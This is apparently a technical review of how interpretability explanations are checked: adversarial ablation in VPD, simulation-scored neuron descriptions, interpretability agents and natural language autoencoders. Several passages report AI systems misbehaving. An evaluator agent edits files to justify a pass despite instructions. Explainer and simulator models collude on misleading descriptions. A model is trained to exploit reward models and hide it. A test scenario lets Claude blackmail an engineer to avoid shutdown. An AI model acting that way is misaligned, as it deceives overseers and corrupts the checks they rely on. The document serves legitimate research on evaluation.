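The published dimensions of the network that assigns the importances imply about 540 million parameters, compared with 28 million in the matrices it helps to explain. A network of that size could probably learn to pick, for each text, a few pieces that happen to produce the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that if they trained on outputs from the important pieces alone, nearly perfect reconstruction would be trivial and would not show that they had captured more of the computation. The losses with random and adversarial removal are meant to prevent this.

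### Results on a small language model

The target model has four layers and 67 million parameters, including its word embeddings, which VPD did not decompose. VPD split the model's 24 other weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 were important at any one position.

Pretraining compute recovered is one measure of the damage from removal. An altered network recovers 30% if it predicts text as well as the original did 30% of the way through its training. All the altered networks in the table omit the remainder.

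| Pieces kept | Loss on new text | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important pieces, plus random fractions of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The 82% shows that the pieces nearly add up to the original weights. That test doesn't use the importances, so it isn't evidence that they are right. The last row is the relevant one for anyone who treats the important pieces as the explanation. The percentages may make the damage look worse than it is, since a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computation late in training.

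The adversarial test starts a new search on a batch of 128 texts and measures how far the output diverges from the original.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, the divergence was about 0.24 with random removal in randomly chosen subsets of the matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues note in the web version of the paper that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67.2. A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most the natural logarithm of 50,277, about 10.8.

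Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 steps of adversarial search and not at all robust to 160 or more. At 160 steps, altering only pieces that are supposed to be at least partly unimportant makes the predictions worse than a uniform guess. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* lists the properties that training aims for and concludes that with them "we can be confident that we've found real, computational structure". But the paper's results show that the decomposition has one of these properties, robustness to removal, only against a weak search.

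### A circuit of six pieces and a circuit of 150

The team also used adversarial removal to find circuits for single predictions. After "The princess lost", the original network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping the pieces fixed, they looked for the smallest set that still predicted "her", first when fully removing the rest and then with random and adversarial removal. The table gives the probability of "her" in each test.

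| Circuit found with | Pieces | Full removal of the rest | Random removal | Adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial removal | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit is easy to interpret. Four pieces carry the female gender of "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and favor a pronoun. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But it predicts "her" more confidently than the whole network does, which suggests that some of the removed pieces favor other words. When an adversary can choose which of the removed pieces to restore, the prediction fails after four steps. A search that used only random removal produced a 14-piece circuit that failed just as badly.

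The six pieces correspond closely to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit, but the claim that everything else is irrelevant is false. In their Alignment Forum announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers say that this result casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks, which do not use an adversary. They examined only a handful of prompts, but Drori's tests of pruned circuits suggest the same thing.

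Requiring the explanation to survive adversarial ablation makes it 25 times larger. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main pathways but did not try to understand all 150 pieces. Even this larger circuit is incomplete, since the attack lowers the probability of "her" from 1.000 to 0.443.

### Transcoders under a different replacement

How well a replacement for part of a network works can also depend on the conditions it was trained under. The team trained per-layer transcoders to preserve the network's final output, as VPD does, and tested them in two ways. With clean inputs, each transcoder receives the activations the original network would have at that point. With propagated errors, it receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders. If every transcoder copied its layer faithfully, the two tests would give similar results. The table shows how much the loss rose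 when transcoders replaced all four MLP layers.

| Replacement | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with propagated errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

The transcoders trained with propagated errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which improved their score but had nothing to do with the original layers. The best transcoders did somewhat better than VPD on the test they were trained for, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as an expected consequence of VPD's faithfulness.

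VPD had an advantage because its training included many patterns of partial removal, some similar to both tests. Its stable results therefore show that it doesn't depend on one narrow set of conditions, but they give little evidence of how it would perform under conditions chosen to make it fail.

### Attempts on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to single matrices in larger models. They gave a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth taken from another piece's texts, and asked it to find the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for VPD's pieces from Gemma 2 2B, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for pieces from their own method. They attribute VPD's difficulty in deep networks partly to its training signal, which has to travel back from the final output through all the later layers.

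Cao and colleagues' own method trains the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself. They also tried adding VPD's removal losses, but found "mixed or negative effects" and left them out. Leaving them out may be a sensible way to get readable pieces, but the odd-one-out test measures only whether a piece responds to similar texts. A loss that uses only the active pieces cannot detect whether inactive ones cancel, as in the example with +5 and −5.

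Another way to reduce the computation is to explain only part of the network. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps VPD's four requirements but looks only for the mechanisms that process a chosen set of texts.

### How much robustness to demand

An adversary that is too strong would reject even explanations that most researchers would consider correct. Inactive mechanisms produce harmless interference that normally mostly cancels. Shlegeris thought explanations should be free to omit this interference, but a strong enough adversary could exploit it.

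Suppose 100 inactive pieces each add 0.1 to a score and another 100 each subtract 0.1. Their effects cancel, and removing pieces at random typically shifts the score by only about 0.4. An adversary who removes the 100 negative pieces shifts it by 10. An unrestricted adversary would therefore force the explanation to include all 200 pieces, although the network hardly uses them. This would make the test more sound but less complete.

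Bushnaq and colleagues limit this in their evaluation by making the adversary choose one value of r per piece for the whole batch. If the noise varies from text to text, a choice that shifts the score by 10 on one text will typically shift it by about 0.7 on another. The restriction doesn't protect a pair of pieces that contributes +5 and −5 on every text, because removing the same one does damage everywhere. The restriction also matches how people would use a decomposition. Someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology applies the same removal to every text, and cares whether it does damage on many unrelated ones.

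Training uses a looser restriction to save computation. Each position in each slot of the batch has its own values of r, which carry over to the next batch while the texts change. The adversary gets only three adjustments to adapt to each text. The researchers concede that this is "not principled" and that the adversary could get stuck at values of r that no longer expose anything, so they start a new search for every evaluation.

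Sharing one choice across a batch only partly solves the problem. The adversary still has nearly 39,000 values to adjust for 128 texts, so some of the divergence of 40.2 may come from fitting noise specific to that batch. One could check by applying the same r to new texts, where a systematic flaw would still cause divergence but the effect of fitted noise should mostly disappear.

The test may also be too strict because VPD groups pieces into larger components only after training, so its adversary can separate pieces that belong together. For example, the pieces contributing +5 and −5 could be two halves of a single mechanism that needs more than one rank-one piece and is inactive on this text. If they were kept or removed together, the error would never appear. The researchers do not know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

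They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals someone would realistically make, on the texts where someone would make them. They think an explanation that omits inactive mechanisms is mostly faithful, and that the brevity is usually worth the lost faithfulness. As with causal scrubbing, such omissions are riskier when the explanation has been optimized to pass the check.

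### What a finite search can establish

If the adversary finds a harmful removal, it refutes the claim that every permitted removal is harmless, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once with that removal. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the largest divergence found is only a lower bound on the true maximum. A short search can stop far below that maximum, as the jump from 0.83 at 20 steps to 40.2 at 320 shows. No number of steps guarantees that gradient ascent has found the worst case.

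Random removal provides a statistical guarantee but, like Asiaee's bounds, it doesn't cover the worst case. If 300 independent random removals do no harm to a fixed explanation, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such removals are harmful, but an adversary might still find the harmful ones easily.

VPD rewards decompositions that survive one kind of search over 400,000 training steps, and some may survive because that search works badly on them. A new search with more steps is a better test, but it uses the same basic method and may fail in the same cases. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive and want stronger ones.

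A decomposition that survived every permitted removal would still have the identifiability problem that Méloux and colleagues describe. Across VPD runs with different random starting values, the most similar pieces from two runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained pieces, where 1 means identical up to scale. The researchers think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

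## Explanations written by language models and graded by simulation or by comparison with published findings

Decomposing a network produces thousands of pieces but doesn't describe what each one does. Writing the descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers now leave most of the writing, and usually the grading, to language models.

### Predicting activity from a description

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual way to grade the description of a neuron. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using only the description and some passages to predict how active it would be on each token (a word or part of a word). The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations,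 so perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones about 0. The method is still in use. For example, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses one of Google's Gemini models to predict activations on a scale from 0 to 10.

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8. It raised the scores by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples to a description, then revise the description based on how active the neuron was on them. This is a fairly benign form of optimization because each revision uses new evidence about the neuron.

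The score's ability to detect errors in a description depends on the passages in the test. Bills and colleagues used five passages that contained the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. EleutherAI, a research group that also grades such descriptions, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a neuron behaves like this, and an explainer describes it as responding to "the word 'stop'". The activations below are invented, and the simulator predicts an activation of 10 whenever the description applies.

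| Passage | Why it is in the test | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't stop now | strong activation | 10 | 10 |
| They won't stop talking | strong activation | 9 | 10 |
| Please don't stop the music | strong activation | 8 | 10 |
| The soup was cold | random | 0 | 0 |
| She lives in Leeds | random | 0 | 0 |
| Open the second file | random | 0 | 0 |
| The bus stop is closed | matches the description | 0 | 10 |
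| Stop at the red light | matches the description | 0 | 10 |
| We had to stop for petrol | matches the description | 0 | 10 |

On the first six passages, the broad description gets a correlation of 0.99, and the correct description would get the same score because it would lead to the same predictions. Their predictions differ only on the last three passages. When those are included, the broad description's correlation falls to 0.50, while the correct one's stays at 0.99.

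The usual selection rarely includes passages that contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't" before it. If one passage in 200 is like this, five random passages will include at least one such passage only 2.5% of the time. The broad description will therefore usually pass again on new passages selected in the same way.

Researchers describe this fault in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages matching the description that activate the neuron, and recall is the share of passages activating the neuron that match the description. On the nine passages, the broad description has perfect recall, but its precision is only 0.5. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most existing evaluations check only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, which measures recall but not precision. The same criticism applies to studies with human raters, so replacing the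 simulator with a person wouldn't fix the problem.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall for 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that matched each description. To test recall, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated each neuron. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

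Among these neurons, a combined measure of precision and recall had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow weakens any correlation, so the score could still separate good descriptions from bad ones across all neurons. But a description that scored 0.95 was apparently no more accurate than one that scored 0.8, and anyone who picks the highest-scoring candidate assumes that such differences reflect accuracy.

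Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these neurons as described. One example uses the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the activations they had for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. On most of their tasks, swapping the activations of neurons chosen for how well a relevant description scored had about as much effect as swapping those of random neurons. Neurons chosen directly for how well their activations tracked the concept had a much larger effect. So the network depended on some neurons in those layers, but the scored descriptions did not identify them well.

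Testing precision adds work because someone has to produce passages that match each description, and it may be unclear which passages match. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's dataset contain the phrase "related to". With a description such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", a tester cannot tell whether a passage about lasagne matches. Vague wording makes a description hard to refute and lets a simulator interpret it in whichever way fits the passages.

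### Selecting and training for the score

Transluce, a research organization, optimized descriptions for the simulation score much more heavily. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. A simulator scored the candidates, and the team trained a new explainer to write descriptions like the winners. They then generated 25 candidates from this explainer for each of the model's 458,752 neurons and kept the best. (They did all this separately for positive and negative activations, since these neurons can have both.)

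Selecting the highest-scoring explanation does seem to help. Choi and colleagues show five candidates for one neuron, with scores between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring one lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Another, which scored 0.08, wrongly described the pattern as mentions of stability and reliability. The gains diminish quickly as the number of candidates grows, but training the explainer on the highest-scoring explanations helps further. The original explainer would need about 150 attempts to match the average score the trained one reaches with 50.

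Choi and colleagues also trained the simulator. The first version learned to predict activations from randomly chosen candidate descriptions. They used it to pick the best candidates for other neurons, trained the final simulator on those, and then used the final simulator to select the examples for training the explainer. They acknowledge that a simulator trained this way might learn patterns that people cannot interpret, and give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to a human reader.

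To check the result, they compared the automatic descriptions of 100 neurons with those of a human expert, and scored both sets on passages that had not been used to choose the descriptions.

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automatic one scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by Transluce | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B without extra training | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

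The explainer still outscores the human when a different simulator is used, so it had not merely learned the quirks of the simulator that selected its training data. However, the explainer had 25 attempts per neuron, and the human, who could also see the simulator's scores and revise, had about three. Some of the explainer's advantage may come from having more attempts.

Neither simulator provided an independent check on precision. Choi and colleagues scored descriptions mostly on passages with the strongest activations, adding five random passages for every twenty strongly activating ones to penalize broad descriptions. As in the "stop" example, five random passages seldom reveal that a description is too broad. When people began using the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues concluded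 from this kind of use that precise descriptions, and a score that measures precision, matter in practice.

Other projects train explainers on existing descriptions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tune models to explain internal features, treating the output of earlier interpretability methods as the ground truth. An explainer trained this way can learn the earlier method's errors as well as its successes. Filtering the examples by score can limit this problem. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes an experiment that kept only descriptions scoring above 80% on a test of whether a judge can tell which texts activate a feature. About 15,000 of every 20,000 features passed. Training on them made the explainer significantly better at describing features, but not better than the GPT-5 mini baseline, and the researchers left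 this data out of their final training. The filter also removes features that are hard to describe in words, so a higher average score after filtering is weak evidence of how well the method works on the features a researcher may care about.

### A reward from the target model itself

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train an explainer without a simulator. Their explainer describes features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The reward comes from the real activations of the target model:

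1. The explainer writes several candidate descriptions of a feature.
2. Another language model writes texts that fit each candidate.
3. The target model processes the texts, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of them.
4. Training teaches the explainer to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to a plausible one that scored clearly lower.

This tends to penalize broad descriptions. A model asked for texts containing "stop" may write about bus stops, which wouldn't activate the feature in the earlier example. But since only the highest activation counts, a broad description can still score well if one text happens to activate the feature strongly. The reward also doesn't measure recall, so "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" would get the full reward even though the feature is also active after "won't".

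He and colleagues tested the explainer in three ways after the first round of training on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Generative accuracy, a test very close to the reward, measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature. It rose by 26 points. The input score, which measures how well a description identifies the texts that activate a feature, rose by 20.33 points. The output score, which concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes and was never rewarded in training, rose by only 5 points.

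The comparison with descriptions by GPT-5 is more encouraging. In the two layers of Gemma 2 9B tested, the trained explainer and GPT-5 had about equal input scores (77.33 against 77.00 in one layer, 84.33 against 86.33 in the other), but the trained explainer had higher output scores (71.00 against 63.33 and 72.33 against 64.00). The training therefore seems to have improved the descriptions in a way that its reward did not directly measure, although most of the first-round gain was on tests that resemble the reward.

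In one example from He and colleagues, a feature is described as responding to film titles containing "Hates". The text written from that description lists three invented titles with the word, and the feature's activation reached 12.44, compared with a previously recorded maximum of 2.969. They take this as confirmation that the description is right. It may also mean that the reward favors descriptions that produce texts packed with cues, unlike the model's usual input. Such texts can show that a word activates a feature without showing what the feature usually responds to.

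Simulation scoring also relies on the simulator interpreting the description literally. But in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025) found that explainer and simulator models acting together could keep scores high with misleading descriptions.

### Agents graded against published findings

Researchers can grade a description of a single neuron by comparing it with the neuron's activity. An explanation of what each part of a circuit contributes to a task is harder to grade, because there are no recorded numbers for a simulator to predict. One solution is to give an AI agent a circuit that human researchers have already explained and see whether the agent reaches the same conclusions.

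Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent receives example prompts for the task and a list of the circuit's components. For each component, it proposes three to five hypotheses, chooses experiments, examines the results and repeats this until it settles on a description. It can see where an attention head attends, swap activations between prompts, and translate intermediate activations into the words they favor. It used these tools about 14 times per component on average. Claude then groups the components by function.

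The researchers took six circuits from earlier studies. Two, in different models, complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The other four compare numbers, complete acronyms, recall the colors of objects, and keep track of which object is in which box.

The judge, GPT-5, read the agent's description of a component and picked the closest match among the human descriptions of the circuit's component groups. The agent's description counted as correct if the human researchers had put the component in that group. The evaluation is therefore a multiple-choice test with two to seven options, depending on the circuit, and a judge that picked at random would be right between 14% and 50% of the time.

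The agent usually did well on this test without fully matching the experts, but so did a much simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in one pass. Haklay and colleagues value the agent's ability to test its own hypotheses on new prompts, but the agent gets no credit for this when only final answers are compared.

Some disagreements also came from the experts' mistakes. An earlier study had described one head as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A more accurate description of this head could therefore lose marks, which is a failure of completeness.

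### Findings the agent already knew

An agent can also pass by remembering the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the name-completion circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and described their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of knowing the findings. On other tasks, Claude didn't recall the study but could often guess a plausible mechanism. For example, its guess at the algorithm for tracking objects in boxes resembled the published one.

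This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognized the name-completion task, and most of its descriptions did not use the original paper's terms. The clearest sign of recognition was that the one-pass system called a head a "name mover", which is the paper's term. The answers also contained mistakes, so an imperfect score is not evidence that an agent worked out the answer itself.

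To find out how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers corrupted the experimental results by mixing them with a randomly shuffled version:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

The results are intact at α = 0 and completely shuffled at α = 1. Both systems did much worse once α exceeded 0.7, so they were using the evidence, since shuffling wouldn't affect a system that only recited what it remembered. Below 0.7, their accuracy hardly changed. They may have recovered the pattern from the noisy results or filled the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't show which. It also covered only the name-completion task.

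Removing the famous circuits from the test would make it harder for an agent to pass by recalling published findings, but the agent could still make informed guesses. Researchers have explained few circuits in detail, and most of those explanations involve the same few functions, such as copying a name or attending to the previous token. An agent that knows these functions can make good guesses about a new circuit. These guesses are useful starting points for a researcher, but a grade based on them overstates how well the agent will do when a circuit works in an unfamiliar way.

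### Exchanging components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely affect the network. They swap the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately swap the weights that determine what it copies from there. They measure how much each swap changes the next-word probabilities and use the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

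A silhouette score then compares each head's distance to the other heads in its group with its distance to the nearest other group. It approaches 1 if the groups are compact and well separated, and is negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own. The table gives average scores for the five tasks tested.

| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent | One-pass system |
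|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Name completion, Pythia 160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every task, but their average scores were close to zero or below it. In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the experts' groupings. For name completion in Pythia, there was almost no relationship.

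The test grades only the grouping, so an agent that sorts the heads correctly loses no points for describing every group falsely. The test can also penalize a correct grouping if two heads do the same job but need their inputs in different forms, because swapping them would disrupt the network.

Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, which makes the score a target for optimization. On the acronym task, the agent's groupings averaged −0.02, but the best one scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. The one-pass system's best grouping also scored 0.30. The acronym circuit has eight heads, which can be split into three groups in only 966 ways. Anyone who has measured the distances could score them all and pick the best without an agent, much as beam search found high-scoring word rankings without a theory of which words mattered. A grouping that outscores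 the experts' after such a search may not be better. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and say that it doesn't address all the pitfalls they found.

### Running the code behind the report

A judge that reads only an agent's conclusions cannot tell whether the experiments support them. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that also runs the code. It checks whether a project's claims fit its evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings extend to new data, another model or a related task. They applied it to 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by an AI agent and 10 by human researchers.

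More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, which covers the fit between claims and evidence. The share of findings that were false could be lower, because many failures were missing packages or shape errors in the code, some of which the agent had fixed a few steps later. The scoring was also strict, since the evaluator examined each project three times and counted a failure in any run. If it wrongly failed a check in 5% of runs, it would fail that check for about 14% of sound projects.

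Some individual failures are more serious. In one project on name completion, the agent's proposed circuit retained −4.2% of the network's performance, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name, yet the report claimed strong support for the hypothesis. In another, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. A third report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that the agent had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was higher, at 0.72.

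Human experts who used the same checklists found 87 problems. The evaluator caught 67 of these and reported 51 others. The evaluator typically took less than half an hour on an agent's project, while the humans averaged 2.2 hours per project. But the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them examined each project, so the count of 51 extra problems depends on limited checking.

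The full evaluator, which could run the code, agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, while versions that couldn't run anything agreed only about 45% of the time. The restricted versions tended to fail too many projects, probably partly because the checklists cover whether code runs and results replicate, which a reader of the report cannot confirm.

An evaluator that can run code can also interfere with it. In early tests, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although it had been told not to. Stricter instructions and limits on file access mostly stopped this, but Bai and colleagues report that the evaluator still sometimes altered code it was supposed to copy exactly.

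Rerunning an experiment confirms what it measured, but the experiment may have been the wrong one. Drori's pruned circuits with the wrong pronoun rule would pass every rerun on the original prompts. The checks on new data could catch them if the evaluator included sentences in which both names have the same gender.

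## Text explanations trained to reconstruct a model's activations

Explanations can be checked against published findings only when people have already studied the thing being explained. In May 2026, Anthropic released a method that can score a description of any activation without a known answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to turn an activation into English text and a second to turn the text back into an activation. The closer the reconstructed activation is to the original, the better the score. Both models are trained on this score, so the model that checks the explanations is trained together with the model that writes them.

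### From activation to text and back

The explainer, called the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation inserted in place of one token. It has no access to the text that produced the activation. The checker, called the reconstructor, consists of the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final step that outputs an activation.

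Let h be the original activation, scaled to length 1, z the description, and ĥ(z) the reconstruction. The loss is

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, averaged over many activations and descriptions. Results usually appear as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.8, and the reconstructions have an error of 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average.

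An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave Claude snippets of text that broke off at a random point and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" there to predict the next word. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summaries. Claude never saw the activations, so the summaries are guesses based on the text. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. After this stage, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

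Reinforcement learning then raises it further. For the open models, each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor turns each description into an activation. The reward is the squared error with a minus sign, so smaller errors earn more.
3. Training makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point.
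4. The reconstructor takes an ordinary training step towards predicting the original activations from the new descriptions.

The finished systems reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without Claude's summaries, the text became garbled even though the FVE increased.

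The objective doesn't require the text to be true either. Suppose a verbalizer describes every passage about dogs as being about cats, and vice versa. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions can learn to output a dog activation for the word "cats", and in principle the loss can be as low as with correct descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

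Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), his system's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Identifying one candidate among 1,000 takes about ten bits, and a false sentence can easily carry that much.

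### Evidence that the explanations are useful

The explanations have nevertheless helped researchers find problems they could confirm independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that language long before the answer began and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they later found such data.

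Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the method in an auditing task. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find this motive behind the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. It never had access to the data that had taught the model this motive.

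This is good evidence that the explanations help an auditor, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the knowledge it was supposed to find in the activations. A tool that is usually wrong can also help an auditor if it sometimes suggests a lead worth checking.

Steering provides a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 normally follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this description, along with related words. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house",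 though some of these lines were odd.

The result suggests that the reconstructor gives "mouse" something like its ordinary meaning. It doesn't fully confirm the original description, because a strong push towards "mouse" might work whether or not the model had planned to write "rabbit". In another experiment, a prompt rewarded even numbers, and the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description. The model then chose odd numbers more often than it did after a push in a random direction, but the researchers could not reproduce this behavior through the public version of the model.

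Later experiments on math problems show the value of a stricter control, which is to steer the model with an edit made for a different problem. Researchers looked for mistakes in the descriptions of Gemma 3 27B's activations, corrected them, and steered the model with the difference. In one case, Gemma had wrongly answered 561, the smallest Carmichael number (a kind of number that resembles a prime), and the description mentioned Carmichael numbers. Editing them out led Gemma to the right answer. But across 65 problems chosen as promising for steering, a problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, while the edit from a randomly chosen other problem did so in 10. Many of the corrections therefore probably came from disturbing the activation rather than from the content of the edit.

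Auditors are often most interested in beliefs that the model never expresses, which are also the hardest to check. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, one description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Because nobody can directly check whether Claude believed this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect such a belief. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in tests than in ordinary use, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the rate as expected. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. They conclude that the rate moves in the same direction as the belief, but that a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

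### How many of the claims are true

Claims about the input text are easier to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary passages and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge each claim in the descriptions. About 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details, such as quotations. False claims were usually related to the passage. For example, a description for a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention but that came from the right dynasty.

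If the reconstructor is a good checker, false claims should contribute little to the reconstruction. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the error grew. On average, deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual passages were noisy, and they call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

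Repetition is another clue that a claim is true. When they ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of each passage, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the explanations for recurring themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Repeated claims may be more accurate partly because themes recur more often than details and are also more often true. The repetitions are also not independent, since one verbalizer is describing nearly the same text each time.

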